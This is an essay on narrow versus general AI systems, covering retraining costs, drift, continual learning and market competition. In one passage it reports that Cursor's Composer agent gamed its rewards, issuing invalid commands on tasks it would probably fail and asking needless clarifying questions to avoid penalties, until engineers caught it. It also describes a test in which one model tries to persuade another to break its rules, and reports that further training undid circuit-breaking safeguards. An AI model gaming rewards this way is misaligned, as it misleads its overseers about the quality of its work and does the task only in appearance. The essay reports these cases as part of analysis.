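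*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail its current task, and that adjusts its alarm threshold as it gains experience. The monitor flagged 94.1% of failing attempts before they ended when it learned only from successful attempts, but 29.4% when it learned from every attempt, probably because it came to treat warning signs as normal. Its false alarms also fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, so an owner who looked only at false alarms would have thought it was improving.

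A growing memory, even with a rising score, can be an equally misleading sign of learning. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) followed an agent that converts databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Over seven rounds, its memory grew to 311 entries, and its score for matching reference conversions rose from 0.141 to 0.155. But the memory held only counter-examples, and no verified experience, until the last round, when it held one verified entry.

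Storing more lessons can make a system perform worse. In *Living Context Graphs*, a store that accepted every rule held more rules than a filtered store but performed worse on all three databases. The test also gave the system unusually good feedback, because after a wrong answer it could try up to ten times to match the known correct one. The paper acknowledges that feedback in real use is weaker.

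Fraud detection models are especially hard to keep updated because feedback is often late or missing. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine, and if it lets a fraudulent one through, the customer may not report it for weeks. If the bank labeled every blocked payment as fraud, it would train the model on the model's own mistakes. The bank can let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to find out which are fraudulent, but it has to pay for the fraud it lets through.

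### What it costs to test each version

Updating a system to fix new errors can bring back old ones. *ESCROW* (2026) measured this on software agents that follow a company's policies. It replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback from real use, with 210 cases in each, and revised the agents' stored instructions after each period. One version of the procedure kept the cases it had already solved and checked every revision against them, while the other discarded them. Over the four rounds, the pass rate on past problems fell from 85.7% to 70% without the old cases but stayed near 84% with them. The agents handled new cases about equally well under both procedures.

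An owner who wants frequent updates therefore needs a test set that grows with the system. The cost of running the tests depends on whether software can grade them. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a program that runs once a week at each factory. It retrains the models when their performance drops, when someone replaces or repairs equipment, or when enough new data has accumulated. Several candidate models then make predictions for past production, where the outcomes are known, and only the best one advances.

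Such tests are cheap because the factory already has the correct answers. Updating a medical device can cost thousands of times more if its developer needs new clinical evidence for each version, even if training the model takes an afternoon.

### How often to retrain

A simple model connects drift to the cost of updating. Suppose the loss from staleness is zero just after an update and then rises steadily, so that after t months the system is losing gt dollars a month. If the owner updates every T months, the loss over one interval is

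$$\int_0^T gt\,dt=\frac{gT^2}{2}$$

Each update costs C, including data collection, training and testing. Dividing the total by T gives the average monthly cost:

$$A(T)=\frac{gT}{2}+\frac{C}{T}$$

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval and its cost:

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}},\qquad A(T^*)=\sqrt{2gC}$$

Suppose g is $1,000, so that each month of delay adds $1,000 to the monthly loss. If an update costs $50,000, the owner should retrain every 10 months, at an average cost of $10,000 a month. If an update costs $500, the best interval is one month and the average cost falls to $1,000 a month. With the same drift, cutting the cost of an update a hundredfold makes the best interval ten times shorter. Cheap automatic testing can therefore make monthly updates worthwhile for a job that seemed to suit a nearly frozen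 system.

The owner doesn't need to find the exact best schedule. In the first example, updating either every 5 months or every 20 months costs $12,500 a month, only 25% more than the best schedule. This may be one reason a plain schedule worked well for the semiconductor material.

The model also shows when an owner should never retrain. Over a working life of L months, one update at the midpoint reduces the total staleness loss from gL²/2 to gL²/4, so it pays only if

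$$C<\frac{gL^2}{4}$$

If g is only $10 and the system will stay in use for five years, that saving is $9,000, so a $50,000 update would waste money even though the system gets slightly worse every month.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes that an owner who monitors the loss, instead of following a schedule, should retrain when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining. If the period is a month, the system in the first example would go 50 months without retraining, at an average cost of $26,000 a month. That is too long because the rule compares a single month's loss with the full cost of an update whose benefits last for many months. In the steady-drift model, the owner should retrain when the monthly loss reaches the lowest possible average monthly cost, which here is $10,000.

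In practice, an update may leave some of the loss in place, and a faulty one can make the system worse, so C should also include the expected damage from bad releases. The loss g depends on both drift and what a newer model could do, and rivals' progress can increase it.

### When the change is sudden

A new scanner or a replaced machine part causes a sudden loss rather than a steadily growing one. Say such a change comes once every ten months on average, and each one costs $10,000 a month until the owner retrains the system. If updates follow a fixed schedule, the expected loss is the same as before, because 0.1 changes a month times $10,000 gives a g of $1,000. With a $50,000 update, the best interval is still 10 months and the average cost is still $10,000 a month.

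But the owner can now do better by watching for the change. If detecting it, collecting data and retraining take half a month, each change costs $5,000 in losses and $50,000 for the update. That averages $5,500 a month, a little over half the cost of the fixed schedule. These numbers are also illustrative and leave out false alarms.

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested a narrow model that predicts interference on a radio network. It measured coverage, which is how often the actual interference stayed within the predicted bound. After an abrupt change, the static model's coverage dropped and never recovered, and passive refitting restored only part of it. For two methods that kept their older data while adapting, coverage dipped to 0.96 and returned to near its earlier level. For a method that discarded its history, coverage initially dipped to 0.87. In another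 test, the network switched to new conditions and then back, and the return did little harm because the original training fitted again.

When old conditions return, restoring an earlier version of a model may be better than training a new one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) accounts for this by assigning separate costs to retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. Alerting makes sense when it is unclear whether conditions have changed or a sensor has broken, since retraining on data from a broken sensor would make the model worse.

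A good trigger should respond before the system fails outright. de Menezes Rebello et al. (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, use one for a process that separates gases. They compare a performance indicator y with its value r after the last optimization, and add up the shortfalls over the cycles:

$$I(n)=\sum_{i=n_0}^{n}\max\left(0,\frac{r-y(i)}{r}\right)$$

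If r is 100 and three cycles reach 99, 101 and 98, the total is 0.01 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.03, because a cycle above r doesn't cancel the shortfalls in the others. The accumulated total triggers retraining, so the plant can retrain before its product goes out of specification. Noisy measurements would raise the total even without drift, so the owner would have to set the trigger level high enough to allow for them.

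### Narrow systems that already learn

#### Code completion

Cursor Tab combines plentiful feedback with cheap tests. Its training rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action (which can be showing nothing), π is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. The company can compute everything on the right-hand side from its logs, as long as the logged actions came from the current model.

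Code completion doesn't strictly require updates every two hours, because less demanding approaches have also produced working products. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. The filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. A developer could retrain such a filter often and leave the large model frozen. For its newer model that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub reports several major updates since launch, not several a day.

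Cursor has since applied its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show how much of them would remain if the company trained on the same data but released updates monthly.

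Composer also found ways to get rewards without doing better work. The company had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Engineers corrected both problems, the second after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits. People still had to check what the model was learning, even with billions of tokens of feedback.

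Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for individual organisations, which would address private knowledge. They report that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches, which a single organisation may not be able to supply.

#### Recommendation and advertising

Only some parts of Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, need frequent updates. Its models hold large tables with an entry for each user or item, and a smaller set of weights that all cases share. Only a few entries change within a short period, so the system sends those to the live servers about once a minute. It updates the shared weights less often, and Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from the delay. They back up the training servers only once a day. If a server fails, it can lose a day of updates, but they found the resulting drop in performance tolerable.

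The newest knowledge is mostly about particular people and products. The entries are weights, but they work somewhat like a memory because each covers a single user or item. General patterns of taste change more slowly, so a system could probably learn them on a longer schedule.

The retraining model shows why updates this frequent are uncommon elsewhere. If an automatic update costs $5, hourly updates are the best choice only when g is about $5.3 million. At that value, a model that went a month without updates would by then be losing $5.3 million a month. A large advertising platform could plausibly lose that much, but a single factory almost certainly wouldn't.

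#### Factory inspection and measurement

Factories can also update a small part of a model without changing the rest. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this to semiconductor manufacturing, where a model estimates measurements of each silicon wafer from production data. Its system, GRAPE, keeps a stable main model and adjusts two small add-on components after each wafer. On two real datasets, it had the best average rank among the fixed and adaptive methods tested. Rank doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so it's hard to say how much a factory would gain over retraining every few batches.

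Suppliers have begun to sell adaptation as a feature. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a tool from the machine-vision software maker MVTec for adapting models to changing production environments. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, warns that such systems can accumulate errors unless someone carefully monitors changes in production. An inspection model could gradually learn to accept a worsening defect, much like the robot monitor that learned from failures.

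### Which jobs can stay frozen?

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and on how each job usually works. Individual workplaces will differ.

| Job | Drift | Private knowledge | Feedback from use | Cost of testing | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein-structure prediction | Almost none | Almost none | Slow, from laboratory work | Low | Frozen model |
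| Reading medical scans | Slow, with jumps when equipment changes | Moderate | Often late | High | Frozen model with monitoring and occasional updates |
| Equipment maintenance | Gradual, with jumps after repairs | High | Sparse, because faults are rare | Moderate | Calibration, external memory and periodic retraining |
| Predicting material quality | Fast | High | Reliable once staff measure a batch | Low | Periodic retraining |
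| Code completion | Moderate | Moderate | Immediate and plentiful | Low | Periodic retraining; faster updates can help |
| Fraud detection | Constant, with opponents who adapt | Moderate | Late and incomplete | Moderate | Frequent retraining, with quick changes to rules |
| Advertising and recommendation | Constant | Moderate | Mostly quick and plentiful | Low | Weight updates during use |

Fraud detection is the hardest to classify, because criminals change their methods in response to the system. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) tested a similar contest. A small general model, the defender, had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them and changed its approach as the defender improved. Without any learning, the defender followed the rules 27.2% of the time. Giving it examples from earlier attacks didn't help (24.1%), but three methods of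 updating its weights raised the rate to 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%. On scenarios the defender had not yet trained on, the best method averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% with examples alone.

This is better evidence for weight updates than the earlier comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where the updates added only about two points to the score achieved with replayed attempts. But the test had just 100 scenarios, and an automatic check scored every attempt. A bank has no such check for the payments it blocks. It may do better to retrain every few days on cases that investigators have confirmed, and let staff add a rule as soon as they spot a new trick.

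A frozen system is adequate for jobs governed by stable physical laws or fixed formats, and for jobs where the loss from drift is smaller than the cost of testing an update. Periodic retraining is enough for most factory work, and probably for code completion. Updates within hours or minutes are worthwhile when the cases a system handles change that quickly, feedback is plentiful and software can catch a bad version before it does much damage. Advertising and recommendation meet all these conditions, but few other narrow jobs do.

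## Will competition drive out narrow systems that stay frozen?

A frozen narrow system can lose its customers to three kinds of rival:

- a narrow system that learns, such as Cursor Tab
- a broad frozen model with an external memory, such as a general chatbot that keeps notes on a firm's rules
- a broad system that learns from all the work people give it, like the AI worker Patel describes

If the narrow system that learns on the job won, it would replace frozen systems in that market, but AI there would stay as narrow as before. Only the two broad rivals could replace narrow systems with broad ones, and one of those rivals is also frozen. Customers who want a system that learns therefore don't necessarily want a broad one, and a narrow system can lose to a general model that has never learned anything on the job.

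### What a firm gains by learning from its customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model competition between two firms whose products improve with use. The firms sell to the same customers over many periods, and everyone buys from whichever firm offers the better deal. Firm i's product has a starting value $s_i$, and gains a further $f_i(n)$ once the firm has served the market for n periods. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ is less than 1. The firms may sell below cost to win customers, but the outcome comes down to one comparison. With the terms rearranged, the entrant E beats the incumbent I exactly when

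$$s_E+F_E\ \ge\ s_I+F_I,\qquad F_i=(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t f_i(N_i+t)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of periods the firm has already served. F is the average value of the firm's learning, weighted towards the near future, if it serves everyone from now on.

For a frozen product, F is zero. Suppose one is worth $100 a year to each customer. A rival that learns is worth only $70 at first, but gains $10 with each year of service until it reaches $120. If δ is 0.9, the rival's F is about $37, so it scores $107 and takes the market immediately by starting out selling below cost. If δ is 0.7, its F is about $19, and the frozen product keeps the market even though the rival would eventually have been better. A developer that expects its product to be obsolete in a few years is in a position like the rival's when δ is 0.7, because it has little time to recover its early losses.

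Whether this kind of lead lasts depends partly on who benefits from the data. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for all of them, as when drivers' data improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data. Hagiu and Wright's example is the Nest thermostat, which learns one household's preferences.

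The condition for winning is the same for across-user and within-user learning, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. In the model, a firm that wins one period wins all later ones, and its advantage grows until it has nothing left to learn. With within-user learning, customers lose more by leaving the longer they stay. They know this, and that a stronger rival would get them a better price later, so the leading firm has to charge less to keep them. The leading firm also has no data advantage with a new customer who has used neither product.

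When products learn in both ways, customers want to pick the one they expect others to pick, because it will improve faster and be hard to leave later. A firm can then stay ahead partly because people expect it to.

Even so, an entrant with less data can overtake the incumbent if its learning curve is steeper or keeps rising for longer. *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright's article for managers, says that people usually overestimate the advantage data gives a firm. Their model assumes that all customers want the same thing, so one firm serves everyone. Real customers want different things, which leaves room for specialists.

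### Could one model learn every job?

The model covers a single product. Hagiu and Wright mention other work on how a firm can reuse data from one market to enter another, but leave that question aside. It matters here because a narrow system that learns from its customers could beat every competitor in the model and still lose to a firm that learns from customers in many other trades.

Patel expects something like this. In June 2025 he argued that a model able to learn on the job might become superintelligent quite quickly without any new algorithms, because its copies would work across the economy and pool what they learned. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he adds that general models already receive millions of different assignments and are exposed to much unwritten knowledge about particular firms and trades. He thinks pooling that knowledge would require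 weight updates because of the storage costs described earlier.

The argument depends on how much a lesson from one job helps with another. Suppose an insurance specialist has learned from a million claims, while a general model has learned from 100,000 claims and 100 million other tasks. If each of the other tasks is worth a fraction τ of a claim, the general model catches up when

$$100{,}000+100{,}000{,}000\,\tau\ \ge\ 1{,}000{,}000$$

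or when τ is at least 0.9%. Even a little transfer would be enough. With none, the general model would have a tenth of the specialist's useful experience, and if training on other tasks damaged what it knew about claims, it would do worse still.

There isn't much evidence on the size of τ. In the simulated bank, lessons from other tasks gave the agents no measurable help on their first attempt at a new one. But that test used written rules, and general habits such as checking one's work may carry over better through weight updates.

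Customers may also refuse to share what an AI learns from their work. A law firm that has spent years working out how to win a certain type of case has little reason to let a supplier teach the method to its competitors. It might accept within-user learning, where the lessons stay in its own copy or memory, but then the supplier can't pool lessons across customers. A specialist supplier would meet the same objection, perhaps more strongly, since all its customers compete with each other.

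Even Patel doesn't expect the first company with a model that learns on the job to dominate the market. In December 2025 he wrote that the ability would probably arrive in stages, as in-context learning did, which would give competitors time to catch up.

### Gwern's case for agents

An older essay, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), contrasts tools, which only advise people, with agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves. Gwern expects agents to win for two reasons.

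Agents are worth more because nobody has to approve each step. If a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends 30 seconds checking every suggestion from a tool, the check adds $0.25 to each task. An agent reliable enough to work unchecked can therefore cost much more to run than the tool and still be cheaper overall.

Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. They can run an experiment, ask for the most informative example or use more computation on a difficult case, while a tool has to learn from whatever data people give it. Gwern concludes that restricting a system to giving advice makes it less useful and less capable.

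This is a good argument for letting AI systems act and learn, but it doesn't favour broad systems over narrow ones. A trading program that places its own orders in one commodity and learns from the results is an agent in Gwern's sense and still narrow. Agents also buy tools, and one that has to decide thousands of times a day whether to retry a failed step may hand that decision to a small model that does nothing else.

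### Why specialists might survive

On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever predicted that competition would produce specialists even among AIs that learn as people do. One company's AI might become the best at litigation and another's the best in another complicated field. He reasoned that becoming excellent at anything takes a lot of computation and experience, and a company that arrives late may decide that repeating the work isn't worthwhile. Patel replied that one company could assign a copy of its model to every job in the economy. Sutskever agreed that the argument was valid, but said his intuition was that this wouldn't happen.

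Patel has the stronger argument if copying a learner is cheap and what the copies learn combines well. If it doesn't, a company with a thousand copies has a thousand separate specialists, each of which still needs experience in its own field. But Sutskever's specialists give little reason to expect AI to stay narrow, because they specialise through what they have spent their time learning and could learn another field if their owners decided to enter it.

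*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, argues for systems that are narrow by design. A general system takes longer to train, needs more checks because people can ask it to do more things, and runs every request through a much larger network. The essay predicts that, with equal data and computing power, a thousand separate narrow networks would outperform one general system at any real business or military objective.

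The terms of that bet favour the narrow side. General developers don't have to work with equal resources, because they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, while a specialist has to recover it from one trade. What a general system learns in one field may also help it in another, a benefit that a thousand separate networks can't get. The essay is more convincing about running costs, since a small network will usually answer faster and more cheaply than a large one.

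### A buyer's choice

A buyer can weigh price against reliability by calculating

$$\text{cost per task}=\text{price}+\text{failure rate}\times\text{cost of a failure}$$

Take a narrow system that costs $0.001 per task and succeeds 97% of the time, and a learning generalist that costs $0.20 and succeeds 99% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. If F is now the cost of a failure, the two cost the same when

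$$0.001+0.03F=0.20+0.01F$$

which gives F = $9.95. The narrow system is better for sorting customer reviews, where a mistake costs almost nothing, and the generalist is better for paying invoices, where a mistake can cost hundreds of dollars.

The break-even point can change a lot. If the narrow system also learned, and reached 98% at a price of $0.002, it would be the better choice up to $19.80. If it stayed frozen and the generalist's price fell to $0.02, the narrow system would be better only below $0.95. A frozen narrow system can therefore lose most of its market even if its own performance stays the same.

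The buyer can also use both systems. Suppose the narrow system gives a confidence score with each answer and passes the 10 least confident cases in every 100 to the generalist. Those 10 include two of the narrow system's three failures, and the generalist fails on 5% of them. The average price is then $0.021 and the failure rate is 1.5%.

| Cost of a failure | Narrow system alone | Learning generalist alone | Narrow system that passes on doubtful cases |
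| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $0.151 | $0.250 | $0.096 |
| $50 | $1.501 | $0.700 | $0.771 |

With these numbers, the combination is the cheapest option when a failure costs between about $1.33 and $35.80. The narrow system still handles 90% of the cases in that range, although by itself it would be more expensive than the generalist when a failure costs more than $9.95. This only works if the narrow system's confidence scores are good, because it will keep cases it should pass on if its wrong answers get high scores.

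Software that divides work this way is already on the market. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, programs such as Sakana's Fugu send most tasks to cheaper specialists and reserve the most capable models for hard cases.

The calculation leaves out the cost of building the narrow system. When a failure costs $5, the narrow system alone saves $0.099 per task compared with the generalist, so it needs about 505,000 tasks to recover a $50,000 development cost. This is the problem for the biologist in Patel's story, whose small, changing tasks would never reach that volume. The calculation also ignores speed, which can be enough on its own to determine which system to use. A system that chooses advertisements while a page loads can't take several seconds to produce a better answer.

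### The decision models of October 2026

In October 2026, Microsoft and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released models for cheap, quick decisions. A decision model picks an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. For example, it might choose which department should handle a complaint. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two on 1 October, and *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) introduced Microsoft's on 9 October.

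A PYMNTS summary, for example, gives Microsoft's speed and cost figures for Decision-1 together, but they come from different tests. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) reports them separately. On Microsoft's benchmarks, Decision-1 was about 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in median response time. The claim that it cost one two-hundredth as much comes from Microsoft's Xbox researchers, who used it to sort more than 10,000 pieces of customer feedback. In that test it was a little over 14 times faster, and Microsoft calls the quality of its results competitive. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* notes that nobody has independently verified the company's results.

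The 200-fold price difference matters little when mistakes are expensive, because both prices are small. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Decision-1 and nothing for output, so a 1,000-token message costs $0.000042. If the Xbox ratio held, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $0.0084 for the same message. Decision-1 would save less than a cent, so GPT-6 Sol would be worth the higher price if it were one percentage point more accurate and a mistake cost more than about 84 cents. Decision-1 therefore suits high-volume sorting, but its low price doesn't justify using it for decisions with serious consequences unless it is about as accurate as the alternative.

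The saving is also much smaller compared with cheap general models. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis to companies, charges 4.2 cents per million tokens for its own decision model. It gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that classifies 100 million search keywords a day at four tokens each, and estimates that its model would cost about 70% less than the average for the cheapest general models from leading developers. The retailer would pay about $504 a month at the listed price, which implies about $1,680 for the cheap general models. It would save less than $1,200 a month on three billion classifications, while a change of one percentage point in accuracy would change the number of correct classifications by 30 million.

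A model's accuracy can vary a lot by task. IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出开放权重决策 AI 模型 Clef-omni，新增支持音频 / 视频输入* reports that Clef-flash, Cloudflare's cheapest model, scored 97.7 on a test about household appliances, while the more expensive Clef scored 83.0. But on a test of sorting users' requests into categories, where some requests fit none of them, Clef-flash scored 66.8 and Clef scored 97.4. A buyer therefore can't use an overall ranking to predict how such a model will do on the buyer's own cases. Snowflake reports that its model ranked first among 72 on a set of 29 decision benchmarks, but with a score of only 57.63 after adjusting for lucky guesses.

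These models are less narrow than they look. Microsoft trained Decision-1 from Qwen3.5-9B, the same general language model that Mirtaheri and colleagues used in their experiments. A user gives it a situation, a question and a list of possible answers. The question can be about game reviews, computer code or a failing server, so although the model's output is tightly limited, its knowledge covers more than one domain. Clef-omni, which Cloudflare released on 9 October, also comes from a general model and accepts text, images, audio and video.

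The model's breadth helps to explain its low price. It can serve thousands of customers with different questions, so no single customer has to generate half a million tasks to repay the cost of building it. A specialist model for one company's complaints would have to compete with a general model that someone has already stripped down to answer multiple-choice questions.

Competition among the suppliers is intense. Eight days after launching Clef-flash, Cloudflare cut its input price from $0.09 to $0.038 per million tokens and reduced the longest input it accepts from 64,000 tokens to 24,000. Low prices may be a problem for policy proposals that depend on narrow AI being profitable to make.

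Cloudflare launched Clef with an optional service that lets developers train decision models further on their own data. They could use it to retrain a model periodically on data from its use. Microsoft announced Decision-1.1 on 18 November, 40 days after the first version. Releases this quick let buyers get a better frozen model every few weeks without asking for one that learns, though they are not evidence of on-the-job learning.

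### Specialists built on general models

A model specialized for one job can be retrained for another. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how the company took MAI-Code-1-Flash, a model it had trained for GitHub's programming assistant, and trained it further for work in Excel. Microsoft claims that the result matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a lower cost. A small model should do best on common tasks, and The Decoder doubts that Microsoft's small models can match OpenAI's performance overall. If Microsoft's claim is right, though, much of what the model had learned from programming was useful in spreadsheets, or at least did no harm there, which mildly supports the pooling argument.

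Similarly, in customer service, a decision model that sends complaints to the right team does a narrow job using a broad model's knowledge of language. The three Clef models scored between 90.9 and 94.8 on a standard test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. However, a model can recognise that a customer wants to dispute a payment without knowing the bank's private rules for handling disputes.

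Some specialist products use a general model rather than a specialist one. The start-up Model ML sells software that prepares presentations and spreadsheets for financial firms. OpenAI's *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the software runs on OpenAI's general model, and reports that a custom company summary now takes 5 minutes instead of about an hour. OpenAI is advertising its own model, so the time saving needs independent confirmation, but the product's design is clear enough.

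| System | Built on | Knowledge | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model | Broad | Choosing among fixed answers on any subject |
| Clef-omni | A general model for text, images, audio and video | Broad | Choosing among fixed answers on any subject |
| Microsoft's Excel model | A programming model | Probably broad | Spreadsheet work |
| Model ML's product | GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model | Broad | Financial documents |
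| Kuaishou's GR4AD | Its own small network, with advertisement codes from a general model | Narrow | Choosing advertisements |

Only the advertising system is narrow in knowledge. The others are narrow in use, which gives their customers low prices or a convenient product. These systems show that specialised products can sell, but they are poor evidence that systems with narrow knowledge can compete.

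### Domain models that general ones overtook

Developers have also tried to build domain knowledge into the model from the start. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model, on text that was slightly more than half financial. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, outscored BloombergGPT on tests of financial sentiment and on questions about company reports.

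A closer comparison comes from medicine, where a general model outscored one adapted to the field. Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical version of its general PaLM 2 model, answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reports a score of 90.2% using GPT-4 without fine-tuning it on medical data. For each new question, the researchers' software found similar questions in a store of solved examples and added them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. It also asked GPT-4 each question several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer.

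Here, a broad frozen model with an external memory (the store) beat a specialist. The researchers filled the store from a training set, so the system wasn't learning on the job, but a hospital could add its own cases in the same way. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because GPT-4 was also a stronger model than the specialist. A medical version of GPT-4 might have done even better.

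In both cases, the specialist stayed the same while general models improved, and a general model overtook it without learning anything from use. A specialist's developer can respond by starting again from the newest general model, as Microsoft plans to do with future versions of Decision-1, but each new base makes the specialist a little more dependent on another developer's general model. General models have kept improving since. PYMNTS reports that by October 2026, Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon had a top score on finance, legal and tax tasks.

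General models are strongest at text, so specialist models in finance, law and medicine are the most exposed. Narrow systems have better prospects where the inputs are data that general models rarely handle, such as wafer-sensor readings or click records, and where answers must arrive within milliseconds. Many systems in those markets already keep learning or are regularly retrained, so competition there is more likely to drive out frozen systems than narrow ones. Protein-structure prediction has almost no drift, so a system for it could stay both narrow and frozen until someone builds a more accurate one.

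## Does a narrow system stay narrow once it learns on the job?

Suppose a factory buys an assistant that knows about pumps and little else, and lets it learn from every repair for a year. It could learn much more about pumps. It could also learn the mechanics' names and shifts and the layout of the factory's computer network, because the repair records mention them. And it could become a faster learner, able to master the manual for an unfamiliar machine in a day instead of a month.

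Learning more about pumps deepens the assistant's knowledge without broadening it, while learning about the network or the staff does broaden it. Getting better at learning in general adds no new domain by itself, but it makes every later domain easier to learn. The assistant's score on pump repairs could rise in all of these cases, so the owner can't tell from that score alone which changes have happened.

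Most experiments on learning in use measure how much a model improves at one kind of task, as in the contest where one model tried to talk another into breaking its rules. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, describes a test that comes closer to adding new domains. The test used Hope, an experimental design in which different parts of the network keep changing at different speeds as the model reads. The model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost Manchu when it learned Kalamang, while a version of Hope with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. The model learned both languages because someone gave it material on both, and few jobs would provide material on two new domains.

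There is less evidence that doing a job makes a system better at learning in general, and the agents in the simulated bank showed no sign of it. Knoche suspects that in-context learning mostly recombines what a model can already represent, while weight updates could form new abstractions. If so, weight updates would be more likely than notes to improve general learning skill, but this is conjecture.

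### What each route leaves behind

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on agents that learn, considers whether people can read an update and whether the update is bounded. The essay calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The table applies similar questions to each route and separates private memory from memory that several systems share. Its last column is a judgement.

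| Route | What grows | Does it last? | Can people read it? | Can the owner undo it? | Effect on breadth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | The material in the current input | No | Yes | It disappears with the session | Temporary, and as wide as the material |
| External memory, one system | Notes, rules or cases | Yes | Yes, if it is text | Usually, by deleting entries | Adds whatever subjects the entries cover |
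| External memory, shared | A common store | Yes | Yes, if it is text and someone has time to read it | With difficulty, once other systems have used or copied an entry | Each system can gain what the others learned |
| Periodic retraining | The knowledge and habits in the weights, at each release | Yes | The training data, but mostly not the weights | Yes, by returning to an earlier release | Depends on the data; the owner can test for it before release |
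| Weight update during use | The knowledge and habits in the weights, continuously | Yes | Mostly not | By restoring an old copy, which loses everything learned since | Depends on the data; it can change before anyone tests |

Two entries in the table need qualifying. Deleting a note doesn't always delete what the system learned from it. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested merges similar entries and derives new lessons from clusters of old ones, so a lesson can remain after the original note is gone. Weight updates can be easier to reverse than the table suggests. Fallah and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. Removing the adapter restores the original model but discards the useful lessons along with the unwanted ones.

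### Why learning might keep a system narrow

A system that learns on the job can learn only what its work contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this by training language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then training them further on Wikipedia articles. The extra training did not restore the missing knowledge. An assistant that reads only about pump repairs should likewise stay ignorant of tax law.

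Learning can also make a system narrower, because training on one domain tends to erode abilities in others. But an owner who wants a narrow system can't rely on this, because developers regard forgetting as a defect and are getting better at preventing it. Fallah and colleagues measured how far the defender's final score on earlier scenarios fell below its best score on them. The drop was 8.9 percentage points when the defender learned from examples in its input, and 4.2 points with the best method of updating its weights. All the scenarios belonged to one task, so the figures don't show how much the defender forgot about unrelated subjects.

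Some apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had learned about biological threats and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The models then performed badly on questions about the subject, but further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, and unrelated training was enough to make it accessible again.

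This matters for specialist products built from general models, such as the decision models that Microsoft and Cloudflare sell. If a supplier hides a general model's other abilities without removing them, ordinary training on the customer's work might bring some of them back. The narrow system would then appear to become broader without having learned anything new.

### Can a narrow skill come from narrow data?

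*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows that training a system only on its own domain from the start, which would be the safest way to get a narrow system, can fail even when the skill itself is narrow.

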